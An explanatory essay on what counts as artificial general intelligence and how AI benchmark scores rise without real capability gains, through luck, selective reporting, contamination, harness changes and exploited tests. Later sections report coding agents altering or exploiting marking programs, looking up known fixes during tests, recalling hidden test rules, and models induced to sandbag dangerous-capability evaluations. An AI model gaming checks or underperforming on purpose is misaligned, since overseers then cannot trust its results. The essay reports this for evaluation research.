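# How to Recognise Artificial General Intelligence When Benchmarks Can Be Gamed

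## What is artificial general intelligence, and what must a criterion for it do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Such a system could reason, learn, remember and plan across many subjects, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal, but neither they nor the researchers who study it share a definition. As of December 2026, two well-informed people can therefore look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

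Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, a University of Maryland graduate student who used it in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, though almost nobody noticed. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested the same term for a book he was working on with the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, and it caught on. It appealed to researchers who felt that their field had spent too long on single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* DeepMind put the phrase in its first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015.

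### Three families of definition

The most common kind of definition compares a system with people across many cognitive, as opposed to physical, tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, quote Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". "Most" sets a lower bar than "all", and "humans" could mean typical adults, trained professionals or the best person alive at each task. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, prefers a comparison with skilled people, because employers do not hire at random. A framework that DeepMind researchers published in March 2026 uses the median of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

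A second family of definitions focuses on learning. The machine-learning researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. He worries that a developer can achieve good performance on any known task with enough data, so performance alone is little guide to how the system would handle an unknown one. Goertzel's early definition already contained part of this idea, since it included learning to solve problems that nobody had foreseen when the system was built.

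The third family is economic. OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Definitions of AGI can classify the same system differently even when everyone agrees on what it does. Suppose the developer of a system called Clerk has collected millions of worked examples from every common office job, including tax returns, insurance claims, contracts and lesson plans. Clerk does these jobs better than people do, with nobody checking each step, and the jobs account for most of the wages paid in its country. By OpenAI's definition, Clerk is AGI. But when a firm invents a new way of coding its invoices, a new employee learns it from three examples, while Clerk needs twenty thousand. By Chollet's definition, Clerk is far from AGI. Under the first family of definitions, the answer depends on whether AGI must handle "most"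 cognitive tasks or "all" of them. Clerk reads, writes, calculates and argues as well as people do, which may well cover "most", but it retains nothing from one day to the next, so it fails on "all".

The families can differ on any given date, even if they converge in the long run. They may well converge, because real offices change their invoices all the time and such a slow learner could soon lose its lead.

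### Training, context and harness

Clerk's developer would probably build it the way today's developers build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. To check whether the model has learned anything that applies beyond those examples, the developer scores it on a test set of examples held back from training. This check works only if nothing from the test set has leaked into the training data.

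A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. During a session, the model can also draw on its context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier exchanges in its current input. It can pick up a rule from its context and apply it well, but this doesn't change its parameters. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, made this distinction in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. He said that putting a user's data in the context is a first step, but that ideally experience would change the model itself over time, and that as of January 2026 nobody had worked out how to do this.

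The harness is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. It can matter as much as the model, and changing it leaves the model's parameters the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning from move to move, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

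### Definition, criterion and benchmark

A definition of AGI states what it is. A criterion states what evidence would justify saying that a particular system has it. A benchmark is one instrument, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Doctors make the same distinctions with diabetes. The disease is a failure to regulate blood sugar, the criterion is a reading above a certain level on more than one occasion, and the instrument is a particular meter. A faulty meter does not discredit the criterion, and a badly chosen threshold does not make the disease less real. People often confuse the three when they argue about AGI, for example by treating a high score on one benchmark as AGI itself.

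Signs also differ in whether their absence rules out AGI or their presence establishes it. A necessary sign is one that every AGI would show, and a sufficient sign is one that only an AGI would show. Learning the new invoice code from a few examples is plausibly necessary but clearly not sufficient. Fletcher and Khan regard benchmark performance in general as probably necessary evidence that can never be sufficient. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, similarly said that Astra's 99.9% result does not prove AGI, because the test's environments, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

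The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that no performance could be sufficient to show intelligence. An enormous look-up table that listed a good reply to every possible typed input would handle any task a person could set by keyboard, but no one would call it intelligent. Maudlin therefore counts good output as evidence only when combined with what is known about how it was produced. He compares this to seeing an apple in a grocer's shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not once the shopper learns that many people have worked hard on making imitation apples.

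The table seems to be a decisive objection to behaviour as a *definition* of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to behaviour as a *criterion*, because a criterion only has to make the rival explanations improbable, and a table covering all conversation would not fit in the visible universe. Maudlin accepts the point about size but thinks it is irrelevant to the concept. For benchmarks, though, the whole difficulty is that the table can be small, since a benchmark of four hundred questions needs only four hundred rows.

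This is a problem of construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is named after. "It's really hard to know that we're measuring [what] we care about," the Stanford computer scientist Amelia Hardy says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025). The problem is worse when the tests were designed for people. A lawyer who passes the bar exam can usually do much that the exam doesn't test, and examiners take that connection for granted. Mitchell argues that it may not hold for a machine with the same score. David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, considers benchmarks reasonable for comparing models but poor guides to what any of them can do in the world.

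### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by four researchers from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, makes the most careful case that AGI already exists. They use a definition from the first family, under which AGI is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson explains in the University of California's account that they want breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with depth in each. They do not require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of working. They propose three tiers of evidence instead of a single test: ordinary conversation and literacy, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, then revolutionary discoveries. They argue that frontier models reach the first two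 tiers and that few people reach the third.

The principle behind this is fairness, since we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence and without looking inside their heads. Maudlin replies that we already know a great deal about what is inside other people's heads, because they have human brains like our own. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds a different weak point: the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses bodily skills as an "anthropocentric bias". A third weak point matters more for testing. To the objection that LLMs need far more data than children, Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but it compares two players at a game both have already learned. Chollet's question is about a game neither has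 seen, so anyone who holds a definition of the second family will think the reply misses his question.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that "we've achieved AGI". The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that he was responding to a definition Fridman himself called perhaps ridiculous: an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang noted that Fridman had not said the company must last. He imagined an agent making a small app that a few billion people use for 50 cents before the business folds, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His example reduces the economic definition to one lucky product, and he described even that only as possible.

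OpenAI came closer to an announcement when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects with the charter's definition. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Brockman believed the model met the bar. Days earlier, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". The launch materials contain no formal claim, Business Standard notes. They do include a score of 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows, which hardly establishes that a system outperforms people at most paid work.

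Hassabis sets a far higher bar within the first family. In January he told Kantrowitz that AGI must have physical skill and every human cognitive capability, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics on Einstein's level or a new genre of art. He thought it was five to ten years away. By May his estimate was about 2030, and in October it was two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In October he defined AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). That definition does not mention physical skill, so his estimate may have changed partly because his definition did.

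Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and would follow three to six years later. In September 2026, Legg thought it premature to declare AGI and still gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

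Hassabis and Legg both mention 2028, but they define AGI differently. Hassabis means something close to Legg's *full* AGI, which would arrive in the early 2030s given the gap Legg expects between minimal and full AGI. Legg's minimal AGI is close to what Chen and colleagues say already exists. People who share a definition can still disagree about the date. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the field's forecasts, adopts Hassabis's January definition but expects no AGI this decade.

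### Four questions to put to any criterion

Whichever definition a person prefers, a criterion for it has to survive some practical questions.

Can a system pass by preparing specifically for this test? Preparation is a problem when it raises the score without improving the ability being tested. It often isn't a problem, since a learner who practises for a driving test usually ends up able to drive. But a developer who knows the questions can build something close to Maudlin's table without intending to cheat.

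Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what was known up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A pass would be extraordinary evidence of general intelligence. But nearly everyone alive would fail, so anyone who treats the test as necessary has to explain why ordinary people count as generally intelligent. Hassabis answers that a human brain did it once, so the ability lies within the human range. That defends the test as a measure of the best human ability, which is a different standard from ordinary people's intelligence.

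A low score may mean that the system lacks the ability, or only that the harness threw away its notes, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Failure to show a sign of general intelligence counts against a system only when general intelligence requires that sign and the test gave the system a fair chance to show it.

Finally, a criterion must make clear who decides whether it has been met, and others must be able to repeat the test. Commercial rights can depend on that decision, as OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its largest early investor, show. Under their 2019 agreement, Microsoft had preferred commercial rights to OpenAI's models up to AGI but not beyond, and by Kahn's account OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been reached. The 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan note that later terms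 required independent experts to check any declaration. By September 2026 the contract no longer had an AGI trigger. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), which an outside team has no way to test for.

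## How can a benchmark score rise without the ability it is meant to measure?

A benchmark score depends on the ability under test, but also on luck, familiarity with the questions, the harness and the program that marks the answers. A developer who wants a higher score can work on any of these. Benchmark gaming is any process, deliberate or not, that raises a score by more than the improvement in the target capability, which is the ability the test's designers set out to measure. Most forms need no dishonesty, and a careful developer may do some without noticing.

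### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, applies her wording to AI tests. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four mechanisms that cause measures to fail and often occur together.

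Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. Similarly, a company that buys whichever AI model tops a leaderboard will probably get a less able model than the score suggests, because the top score usually reflects both ability and luck.

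Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Something similar happened near the top of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects, in which a model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, the tests or the problem description had serious faults. One set of tests failed any fix that lacked a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. At scores around 50%, a higher score probably meant better programming.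 But the faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so to score much above 84%, a model would have to guess what the faulty tests required or have learned it already.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a feature that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a developer training a chatbot to score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Good answers are often long, because informative answers take more words. If the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, the chatbot's answers get longer without getting better.

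Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In AI, the designers of a benchmark want to know what a model can do, while the company that built the model wants to sell it. The model can also change the measure itself, as when a coding agent alters the program that marks its work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, but it warned that later models might not be.

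### How much of a winning score is luck?

A simple model puts numbers on regressional Goodhart. Suppose that each system's score is its ability plus a random error. Count both from their averages, so that an average system has ability 0, and let both follow independent normal distributions (bell curves) with standard deviation 1. Ability then accounts for half of the variance in scores, so the best estimate of a system's ability is half its score:

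expected ability = score × 1 / (1 + 1) = score / 2

A buyer might test 100 such systems and pick the one with the highest score. The standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41, and the largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner scores about 3.5 on average, but its average ability is only about 1.8, and the rest of its score is luck. On a second test with new errors, it would score about 1.8 on average. The buyer still does far better with the winner than with a system picked at random. But the most able of the 100 systems has an average ability of about 2.5, so the winner is often not the most able.

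The exact halving depends on the error being bell-shaped. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Benchmark errors can easily have long tails. If one developer in a thousand has trained on the whole answer key, systems trained that way will take most of the very top places on a large leaderboard, whatever their ability.

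A score can also rise by luck. Suppose the developer of Clerk, the imaginary office system, makes 100 versions that are all equally good, each able to answer exactly half of all possible questions of some kind, and tests them on the same 400 questions. A version's score depends on which questions happen to be in the set, and its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The best of the 100 scores will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, at about 56%. The developer can then report a gain of six points although no version is better than any other. A test four times as long would halve this false gain, to about three points.

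Both calculations assume that the errors of different systems are independent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so they are lucky or unlucky together and the best one stands out less. If the errors of every pair of versions had a correlation of 0.75, the six points would shrink to three. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a lead the best of 27 related versions needs before it counts as evidence of a real advantage. In their illustrative scenarios, the required lead is the same as it would be for between 5 and 19 independent versions.

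Yang and Chen took the number 27 from a real case. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It let a few companies test many variants and publish only the scores they chose.

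Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and withholding the rest. A developer can select among versions, benchmarks, prompts or repeated runs, and every published number may be accurate. Picking the best variant is sensible, since some variants are better, but reporting the same score that decided the choice inflates the result. A developer can avoid this by choosing the variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Singh and colleagues would go further and make every submitted score permanently public. Several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena.

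### What a developer can learn from the scores alone

Testing 100 finished versions and keeping the best gives a developer limited help from the test set, but using each score to guide the next attempt can give much more. The design then gradually fits the chance features of those particular questions, which is called adaptive overfitting. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) names the same kind of adaptive analysis as a main reason published scientific findings are so often false.

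In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The organisers publish the test questions, keep the answers secret and return a score for each submission. Suppose there are 400 yes-or-no questions. Without reading them, the attacker submits 100 lists of random answers. About 50 of the lists score above half, typically around 52%. The attacker keeps these and takes the majority answer to each question to make a final list. Each of the kept lists contains a little information about the secret answers, and the vote combines it, so the final list scores about 61%. With 400 random lists, the final list would score about 71%, while the best single list among the 400 would score only about 57%.

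The attacker has learned nothing about the subject. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, which used 4,000 secret answers for the leaderboard, the final list of answers did no better than chance on 8,000 other questions. Honest developers who keep whichever changes raise their benchmark score are doing a milder version of the same thing, although they don't submit random answers.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, restricts what the organiser reveals. The organiser publishes a competitor's new score only if it beats that competitor's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the competitor sees the old score again. Someone who submits random lists gets the same number back nearly every time and can't tell which lists were slightly better than chance. In the version meant for real competitions, the margin is about one standard error of the difference between the two entries. The worst-case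 error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows far more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of that number.

The Ladder has limits. A competitor with many accounts can collect more information, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. The method also assumes that an organiser holds the answers. Moritz Hardt, one of its inventors, points out in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that researchers have usually published their test sets online. The Ladder cannot stop a developer who has the answers from privately scoring a model as often as they like.

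Adaptive overfitting is not inevitable, though. In a real Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, Blum and Hardt found that scores on the public leaderboard agreed with scores on questions held back until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred such contests, found little sign of serious overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because competitors ignore a score unless it is well above the previous best, which is in effect the Ladder's rule.

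### Seeing the questions, and practising the format

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the public internet, where many benchmarks are stored. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, which also include the fixes that programmers eventually made. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce some of this material. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed a test that required a parameter the problem description did not ask for. Its written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

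Developers try to filter test material out of their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Searching only for identical passages misses paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, and it also misses datasets derived from the benchmark. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has checked. According to Eriksson and colleagues, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that only 9 came with a report of overlap between training and test data.

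A developer can also raise a score without training the model on any of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the phrase "training on the test task" for practices that draw on knowledge of what a test will be like. For example, MMLU is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and small models strongly tend to pick option A, whatever the question. If a developer trains such a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams, it learns to choose among lettered options, and its MMLU score rises even if it has gained no knowledge of history or chemistry.

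Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training a model on the type of task used in a benchmark is "not a malpractice". They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, more than two kilometres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Similarly, the researchers propose giving every model the same ample practice on the type of task before testing. This allows a fair comparison between a strong model that had not practised and a weaker one that had. It is less help in recognising AGI, because a claim of AGI is about whether one model is good enough, not which of two is better, and a score after heavy practice on one format doesn't settle that.

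### Harnesses and marking programs

A developer can also raise a score without changing the model, by improving the software around it, called the harness. A harness that keeps a model's notes from one step to the next, like the one behind Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3, is useful almost anywhere. But suppose an office-work benchmark always presents invoices in one of six layouts. Clerk's developer could write a harness that recognises the six layouts, extracts the figures and passes them to Clerk in a tidy table. Clerk's score would rise, but it would collapse on a seventh layout, because the skill of reading invoices came from the engineer who wrote the harness. Even an honest change of harness makes scores hard to compare over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that the research group significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026.

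An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the marking program. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, but the marking program checks only three lists. The agent can pass by writing a program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the right one. If it has access to the marking program, it may be able to change that too. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *BAITBENCH* measures it by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and checking whether agents take them.

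If a benchmark's tests are faulty, a model can pass a task it hasn't solved without using an exploit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, while others were so strict that they rejected correct fixes. A faulty benchmark can therefore overstate one model's ability and understate another's.

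A system can learn a shortcut without being cunning. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays with collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifier had learned to detect the tube.

### Cheating, optimisation and incentives

Some gaming is cheating, as when a developer knowingly trains on the test answers and presents the score as a fair result. Ordinary optimisation is more common and harder to object to. Engineers try several mixtures of training data, keep the one that gives the best benchmark results, and repeat. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Google and Meta chose the data for their Gemma and Llama 3 models through extensive trials of this kind. After enough rounds, the training data suits the benchmarks, even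 if nobody involved has seen a test answer or meant to mislead anyone.

Whether anyone meant to inflate a score matters for deciding whom to blame, but much less for interpreting the score, because the same amount of inflation is equally misleading either way. Rules against cheating can also only achieve so much, because they would not stop engineers from choosing whatever works best on the benchmarks.

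Researchers throughout the field are under strong pressure to optimise benchmark scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best existing score on a benchmark. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) connects this with the fact that theory can seldom predict how well a modern AI system will work, so researchers run large experiments and see what performs best.

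Commercial incentives add to the academic ones, since a company that spends heavily on a score has little reason to look for flaws in it. Hardt observes that chief executives quote their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to obtain one high score on an ARC-AGI test.

Incentives can also push scores down. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risks, and it places additional duties on their developers. A developer might therefore prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Eriksson and colleagues call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and describe experiments in which researchers got leading models to do badly on dangerous tasks while doing as well as before on harmless ones. So a low score on such a test is weak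 evidence that a model lacks the ability if its developer had a reason to want that score.

### Does the gain carry over to new tasks?

The main objection is that preparing for a test can also teach the ability it measures, as it usually does for a driving test. Practice that improves the wider ability as much as the score is not gaming.

The history of AI gives this reply some support, because competition on a fixed benchmark has led to real improvements. For almost a decade, researchers competed fiercely on ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems classify photographs. The systems that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections too, as Hardt recounts for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, although Goodhart's law implies that the benchmark should have become useless. Researchers also built a collection called ImageNot, designed to be different from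 ImageNet. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

However, although the rankings carried over, a system's accuracy on one collection was a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even when the two were similar. This hardly matters to an engineer choosing between two designs, but it matters a great deal for a claim of AGI, which depends on how capable a system is in absolute terms. Every system in a ranking could fall short of AGI.

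Learning and gaming lead to different results on tasks that are new to both the developer and the model. Suppose a year's work raises Clerk's score on a benchmark from 60% to 80%. An evaluator then writes fresh questions that test the same ability and gives them to both the old and the new version of Clerk. If the new version is again about 20 points ahead, Clerk has learned. If the two versions tie, the developer has gamed the benchmark, knowingly or not. If the old version scores 55% and the new one 60%, about a quarter of the gain has carried over. The evaluator has to test both versions because the fresh questions may be harder, which would lower the new version's score even if all its improvement were real.

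Eriksson and colleagues describe a simpler check that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, using problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4 regularly solved problems classed as easy that were published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones published later. A drop from regular success to none within one difficulty class is much easier to explain by memorisation than by a change in difficulty. But the check tested only one model, so harder new problems could in principle explain part of the drop.

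The problems a carry-over test can detect depend on what the evaluator changes. New questions in the old format expose lucky selection, adaptive overfitting and most contamination. But practice at the format, a harness that suits only one kind of input, and a trick that exploits the marking program all work equally well on new questions, so to catch them the evaluator also has to change the format, the harness or the method of marking.

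The evaluator must also decide how different the new tasks should be. If Clerk has practised tax returns and does well on ones it has never seen, it has acquired a real skill, and an accounting firm could reasonably buy it on that evidence. If it then fails to draw up a staff rota, that doesn't matter to the firm, but anyone who took the tax score as a sign of general intelligence would have to reconsider, because Clerk's improvement did not extend beyond the area it had practised.

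## How much of the rise in AI benchmark scores is gaming?

The share of the rise that comes from gaming depends on the kind of test and the period. On coding tests whose answers are online, gaming can explain more than half of the improvement from one version of a model to a later one, but a much smaller share of the rise since the first systems attempted those tests. On unpublished physics problems, which are hard to game, the best system still gets nearly everything right.

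Researchers usually estimate the effect of gaming by removing one possible source of inflation and testing the model again. They can alter the tasks, block access to the answers, discount questions the model has memorised, or write new questions.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

DeepSWE is a coding benchmark whose designers tried to rule out contamination. According to Epoch AI, they wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public software projects involved, and agents work without internet access. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the marking tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames.

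*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rerun of this comparison with two Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Each model's success rate was nearly a fifth lower on the modified tasks.

Some of that loss may not come from gaming, because an extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. The paper describes no check that the two sets of tasks are equally hard. Testing a model trained before DeepSWE existed could help check this. If it also lost about 15 points, the modified tasks would be harder.

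The same paper has more direct evidence about Kimi from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden marking tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions give no ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. The model could have learned such ranges from a harmony textbook, so this example is weak evidence on its own. But an automatic judge found that the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules during ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In the study that prompted this one, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still applied the old rule. That is hard to explain unless the model remembered the test,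 although none of these figures shows how much the memory raised its score.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of tests for the same program. The agent can see the first set, which checks each feature separately. The second set is held out and combines the features as a user would. For a spreadsheet, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering, and a held-out test might sort a filtered table. Agents pass nearly all the visible tests but do worse on the held-out ones. The gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program, and it is larger for smaller models. An honest but mediocre programmer would show a gap too, since features are harder to combine than to write one at a time. The gap therefore measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program, whether or not the agent gamed the tests.

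### When agents can find the answer

SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Of the two flaws OpenAI reported, tests that reject correct fixes lower scores and memorised fixes raise them. The company did not estimate the net effect, but one of its figures gives an idea of how much memorisation inflates scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points out of 100, about as much as the whole six-month rise. The true inflation could be smaller, because some of the 31 may have been good guesses, or larger, because memorisation may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

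Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended and then dropped, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that is right, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks.

A benchmark made from old public software has another weakness. The real fix is usually still online, so an agent with internet access can find it during the test even if the model never saw it in training. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. Jain measured it for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An automated auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. In 57% of them the agent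 had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had found it in the project's stored history. Cursor then deleted the history, blocked internet access except for downloads of standard software packages, and ran the tests again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Agents often look up answers they could have worked out. The auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points without access to the fixes. If it still solved the tasks it had solved unaided, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. Counting the successes that involved cheating therefore greatly overstates how much cheating raises a score.

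Jain's results on a sister benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, show how blocking access changes the apparent progress from one version to the next:

| Model, highest setting | Ordinary access | Access blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with ordinary access but by only 6.0 points when access is blocked, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappears. OpenAI's models showed smaller differences, of 1 to 4 points.

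Over a longer period, most of the rise in scores comes from better programming, which has usually improved alongside the ability to look up fixes. If the 23.3% from the early days of SWE-bench Pro was entirely genuine, Opus 4.8's 73.0% with access blocked is still a gain of about 50 points, out of an apparent rise of 64. The comparison is rough, since the harnesses probably differed and some tasks are broken.

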